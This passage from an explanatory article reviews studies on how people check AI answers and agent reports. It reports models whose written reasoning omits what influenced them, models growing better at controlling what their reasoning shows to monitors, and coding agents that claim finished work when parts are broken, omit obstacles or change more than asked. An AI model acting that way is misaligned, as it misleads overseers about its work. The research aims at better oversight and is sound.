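Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

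Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column does not support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice.

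The researchers removed that difference by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. The reasoning then had no significant effect, but this restriction excluded the cases where AI help could matter most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

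The list of five diagnoses did worst. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time. Perhaps listing alternatives makes it look as if someone has already considered them properly.

Visual explanations can also add very little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image that highlighted the areas behind each prediction raised accuracy only to 88.5%, and 31% of the changes the image prompted were wrong.

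### Why stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model can write a convincing but unfaithful explanation. To prepare their experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, and also why the wrong answer was correct. In both cases, it produced reasons to support an answer it had already been given.

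Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but the model also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, and the written steps may leave out something that affected the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both are old models, so these rates do not describe current ones. Sun, Wei and colleagues cite later work on the same problem, including Walden's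 *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026).

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled eight of the 60 news items differently when asked for a longer explanation than when asked for a short one. An operator who asks for more detail may therefore get reasons for a new answer instead of a fuller explanation of the first.

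Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has to make a single decision. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and a correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI guessed it. An exact list of a model's internal calculations would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

Faithfulness matters more when the operator needs to know *why* the system gave an answer. Suppose an AI rejects a job applicant and cites a lack of experience, but would have accepted the same application from someone younger. Checking the applicant's work history could easily confirm the stated reason without revealing the age discrimination. Running the application again with a different age might reveal it.

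Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning valuable because other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace it. For an operator, a short or harmless-looking chain of reasoning is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

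One alternative is to look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are making progress at translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation could reveal an influence on the output that the model's own explanation leaves out. It could also be wrong, and an operator could not easily tell, so it seems better suited to specialists who can compare it with other evidence.

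### Whether people open sources, and what they find there

A source helps the operator check a claim only if it is relevant to the claim and the operator reads it. However, just seeing a source may affect how much people trust the answer.

In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Overall, participants opened a source on 26% of the questions where they could.

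| | Opened a source | Did not open one |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Average time per question | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |

Participants chose whether to click on a source, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. Even those who opened a source accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers had found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate, but a page can be long, and the reader still has to find the right sentence and notice that it conflicts with the answer.

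Links can also persuade people who never open them. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links made people less likely to accept it but raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

AI systems often cite sources that do not support their statements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. About 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only about 52% of the sentences had full support from their citations. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements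 in medical answers from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the cited sources. Current systems may do better. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the operator cannot confirm it from the link provided.

Suppose an answer has 100 citations and 25 of them do not support their claims. An operator who opened a quarter of the links at random would find only about six of the bad ones. An operator who opened none would learn nothing about the claims, but seeing the links might make them trust the claims more.

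Showing the relevant passage beside a claim would make the claim easier to check, as the earlier comparison of retrieved passages with whole documents suggested. Participants in the study by Sun, Wei and colleagues also wanted reasoning shown in separate steps, and the researchers recommend linking each step to quoted evidence.

If the model summarises a source passage, the summary is another explanation and may contain the same mistake as the answer. An exact quotation is safer because ordinary software can confirm that it appears in the source. The operator then only has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, and can open the full document if important context might be missing.

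## Questions and reports from agents that do long tasks

An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and may work alone until it finishes. The operator then sees mainly a short report. An operator can compare a quotation with its source in a minute, but can't check several hours of an agent's work that way.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move an online shop's emails to a new mail service. Three doubts could arise, and the developer would benefit most from hearing about each one at a different time.

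| Doubt about | Example | When the developer should hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Do "the shop's emails" include newsletters? | Before the work, or as soon as the agent notices |
| An action | The agent wants to delete a queue of unsent emails | During the work, before the deletion |
| The result | No test has covered refund emails | After the work, in the report |

A confidence score for the finished code would cover only the result. The code could work perfectly and still move newsletters that the developer wanted to leave alone, and the deleted queue would not appear in the code.

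### When to ask

As with checks, a question is worth asking if it saves the operator more time, on average, than it takes to answer. If the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong about the newsletters, and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the developer's time, guessing loses six minutes on average, so a question that takes two minutes to answer is worth asking. If a wrong guess would waste only one minute, the agent should guess.

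Early questions usually save the most work, because a wrong guess is harder to correct once the agent has built on it, and operators take longer to answer once they have turned to other work. But some doubts arise only later, for instance when the agent finds a second set of email templates after an hour. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in the coding tool Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the company says, the model makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI's description does not show how well the model identifies those decisions.

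### Models that seldom ask

An agent can ask about its uncertainty only when it detects it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and an AI model solve together. The person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells the model which pieces to place. The model sees 24 similar pieces but not the target. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces fit that description, the model must ask which one they mean or guess.

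When the researchers replayed recorded instructions, the models mostly guessed instead of asking for clarification. GPT-4.1 asked 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%, yet only 53% of GPT-4.1's placements were right. When the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that each piece was the intended one, its answers were somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.15. Its generation probabilities for the same placements averaged 97% and had a calibration error of 0.44.

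The models' stated uncertainty rose when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. When they kept the instructions the same and added pieces that looked like the right one, errors increased sharply but stated uncertainty hardly rose. Often a model shifted its confidence to one of the look-alikes. A coding agent could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "update the settings file", which sounds clear but is ambiguous if the project has two settings files.

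The researchers then showed recorded moves to 210 people, who judged them as if they had given the instructions. About 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
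| The same, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages often just repeated the instruction, so people had nothing to compare with what they had meant. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making people reject more right moves. An agent can include such a description in any report, and it doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty.

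Expressing doubt helped further when the researchers used the right answers to place it on about half of the wrong moves, which no real system could do. Doubt based on the model's own uncertainty was poorly targeted, since 69% of the moves it marked were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When it marked a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

Compared with the precise description alone, this badly targeted doubt seems to have made people reject more right moves than wrong ones. But neither overall difference was statistically significant, so the harm is possible but not established. Participants also judged recordings and never received a reply to their requests, so the study can't show whether doubt would have led to a better finished puzzle.

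### People check less after answering questions

Asking more questions can prevent misunderstandings, but it also changes how people read the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

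Half the participants answered questions about two of their preferences, and the assistant's prewritten answer followed their choices. The other half got an answer immediately, based on preferences picked at random. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a requirement. One recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
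| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Requested a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted more correct answers and more flawed ones, by similar amounts, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher, so a trust questionnaire could have missed the increase in acceptance.

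People were less likely to catch errors in the parts of an answer that the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with an error in one of those parts and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. Someone who had chosen self-installation and then read a paragraph about it may have felt that the matter was settled. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the difference came from the exchange itself or from seeing a personalised answer.

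The experiment does not show that agents should avoid asking questions, because it gave both groups the same number of flawed answers, whereas real questions should prevent some errors. If people behaved as they did here, they would accept fewer errors as long as questions reduced the number of flawed answers by more than a quarter (39/52 = 0.75). They would also need to request fewer changes.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that software should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about and show which requirements it has checked. For the lock, a line reading "Delivery: two weeks. Your limit: one week" would show the conflict clearly. Marking the whole subject as "covered" might make people check even less.

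Specific warnings may also work better than vague ones. After the experiment, the researchers revealed the errors and asked participants what they had noticed. People who said they had noticed the exact problem accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who noticed nothing (92%). These recollections may be unreliable, but they suggest that people seldom act on a vague suspicion.

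### Information lost in both directions

A larger experiment shows how much can go wrong when a person has to give a model the facts and then use its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms and asked them to imagine the symptoms were their own. Participants had to choose a suitable health service, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they based that choice on. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

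| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 35% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right health service 56% of the time, while people using them did so less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group.

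The gap between the models alone and the people using them is at least 60 percentage points. About 26 of those points come from conversations that never mentioned a relevant condition. The other 34 or more come from conversations that mentioned one but were followed by a final answer that left it out. Missing information therefore probably explains less than half of the gap. This split is rough, because missing information may also have led a model to bury the right condition among wrong ones.

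Participants' omissions also account for only part of the first 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message lacked necessary details, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But the models also responded inconsistently to similar facts. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

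Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Operators may have the same trouble when an agent reports several possibilities without saying how to choose between them.

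The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. Developers should still be wary of testing whether they do with only simulated users. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did.

### Approving actions during the work

Coding agents often stop to ask permission, for example to run a command or open a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about these requests in August and September 2026. The answers are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to represent all developers.

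Developers mostly intervened because the agent wasn't doing what they wanted. It had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or was changing more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned stopping a risky command. Many wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) or when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

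People can approve a permission request without considering the action. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

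Some of these approvals are sensible, since many actions are routine. But knowing about the dangers was not associated with greater care. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

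Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines changed, paid closer attention to four of the seven types of action. A diff may help by giving them something concrete to examine. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview what an action will change, let low-risk actions proceed automatically and ask only about risky ones. Developers might pay more attention if they received fewer requests, but nobody has yet tested this in the survey's setting.

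### Reviewing the finished work

An agent may write too much code for developers to read. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. More than half found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and half admitted to sometimes approving code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Marking doubtful lines could direct developers' attention, but would not show them what work the agent had left undone.

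The agent's own account can be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also complained of tasks ending too soon. OpenAI replied that some testers may have missed late improvements to the models.

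OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Models can therefore get better at the work while getting worse at reporting what stopped them, and developers can improve the reporting without training a new model.

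Longer reports are not necessarily better. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 *pull requests* (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) written with the agent Claude Code in early 2025. The descriptions of these requests had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56 for similar requests written by people. Maintainers accepted 84% of the agent's requests and 91% of the human ones.

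Watanabe and colleagues say that requests rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale. They propose attaching a "confidence card" to requests, listing the agent's plan, assumptions, rejected alternatives and known edge cases. The idea is reasonable, but the study offers little evidence for it. Only two of the 92 rejected requests were rejected for poor design, maintainers closed 59 without giving a reason, and the study did not test whether a card would help.

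### An illustration of a work report

The table shows an invented report on the change to the shop's emails. Before starting, the agent asked about newsletters, and the developer said to leave them on the old service.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unresolved | The refund email template is missing. Placeholder text is in its place, so refund emails are not ready to send. |
| Assumed | Newsletters stay on the old service, as you said. "The shop's emails" includes delivery notices, which you did not mention. |
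| Tested | All 212 existing tests and 9 new ones passed (log attached). A trial order produced the right email. No test covers a failure of the new service. |
| Skipped | The help pages still describe the old service. |
| Changed | 14 files. One change also affects payments: the time limit for outside services is now 30 seconds instead of 10. |
| Other actions | Opened a trial account with the mail service. Read the file containing its password. Deleted nothing. |

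No study has tested a complete report like this, but there is some evidence for each part. OpenAI found that its models left out obstacles like the missing template. A required heading might help, as the instructions in Codex do, although an agent could still write "none" under it. The entry comes first because it needs a decision, and participants in the medical study were poor at picking out what mattered from a conversation.

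The list of assumptions lets the developer compare the agent's interpretation with what they meant, as the precise descriptions did in the puzzle study. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the developer will pay less attention to newsletters because they have already answered a question about them. If the task also has a fixed requirement, such as keeping unsubscribe links working, the report should state separately whether the agent checked it.

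Test results are the easiest part to verify, because the developer can rerun the tests, but they provide little information about situations the tests leave out. In the earlier study of programmers choosing between safer and less safe code, nearly all the solutions passed basic tests despite security flaws. Among the accepted pull requests that people revised in Watanabe and colleagues' study, 48% needed bug fixes. Some of these fixes concerned failures that the agent's code had handled as less serious than they were, which is why the report mentions the untested case of a mail service failure.

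Agents often skip documentation. It needed updating in 29% of the revised requests, including one where the agent had left in installation instructions that no longer applied. The entry on the time limit addresses another frequent complaint, that agents change more than the developer requested.

Only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. Yet when asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 35% of those who gave a usable answer wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, and 19% wanted ways to limit or undo mistakes. A list of actions would help with the first request, and a copy of the project saved before the agent starts would help with part of the second. Restoring the project would not bring back a deleted queue of emails, so deleting one still needs approval beforehand.

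Ordinary software can fill in the changed files, test results and commands from its own records, and can warn the developer if the agent's account differs. Assumptions and skipped work leave no such record, so the developer has to rely on the agent's account of them or compare the result with the original request.
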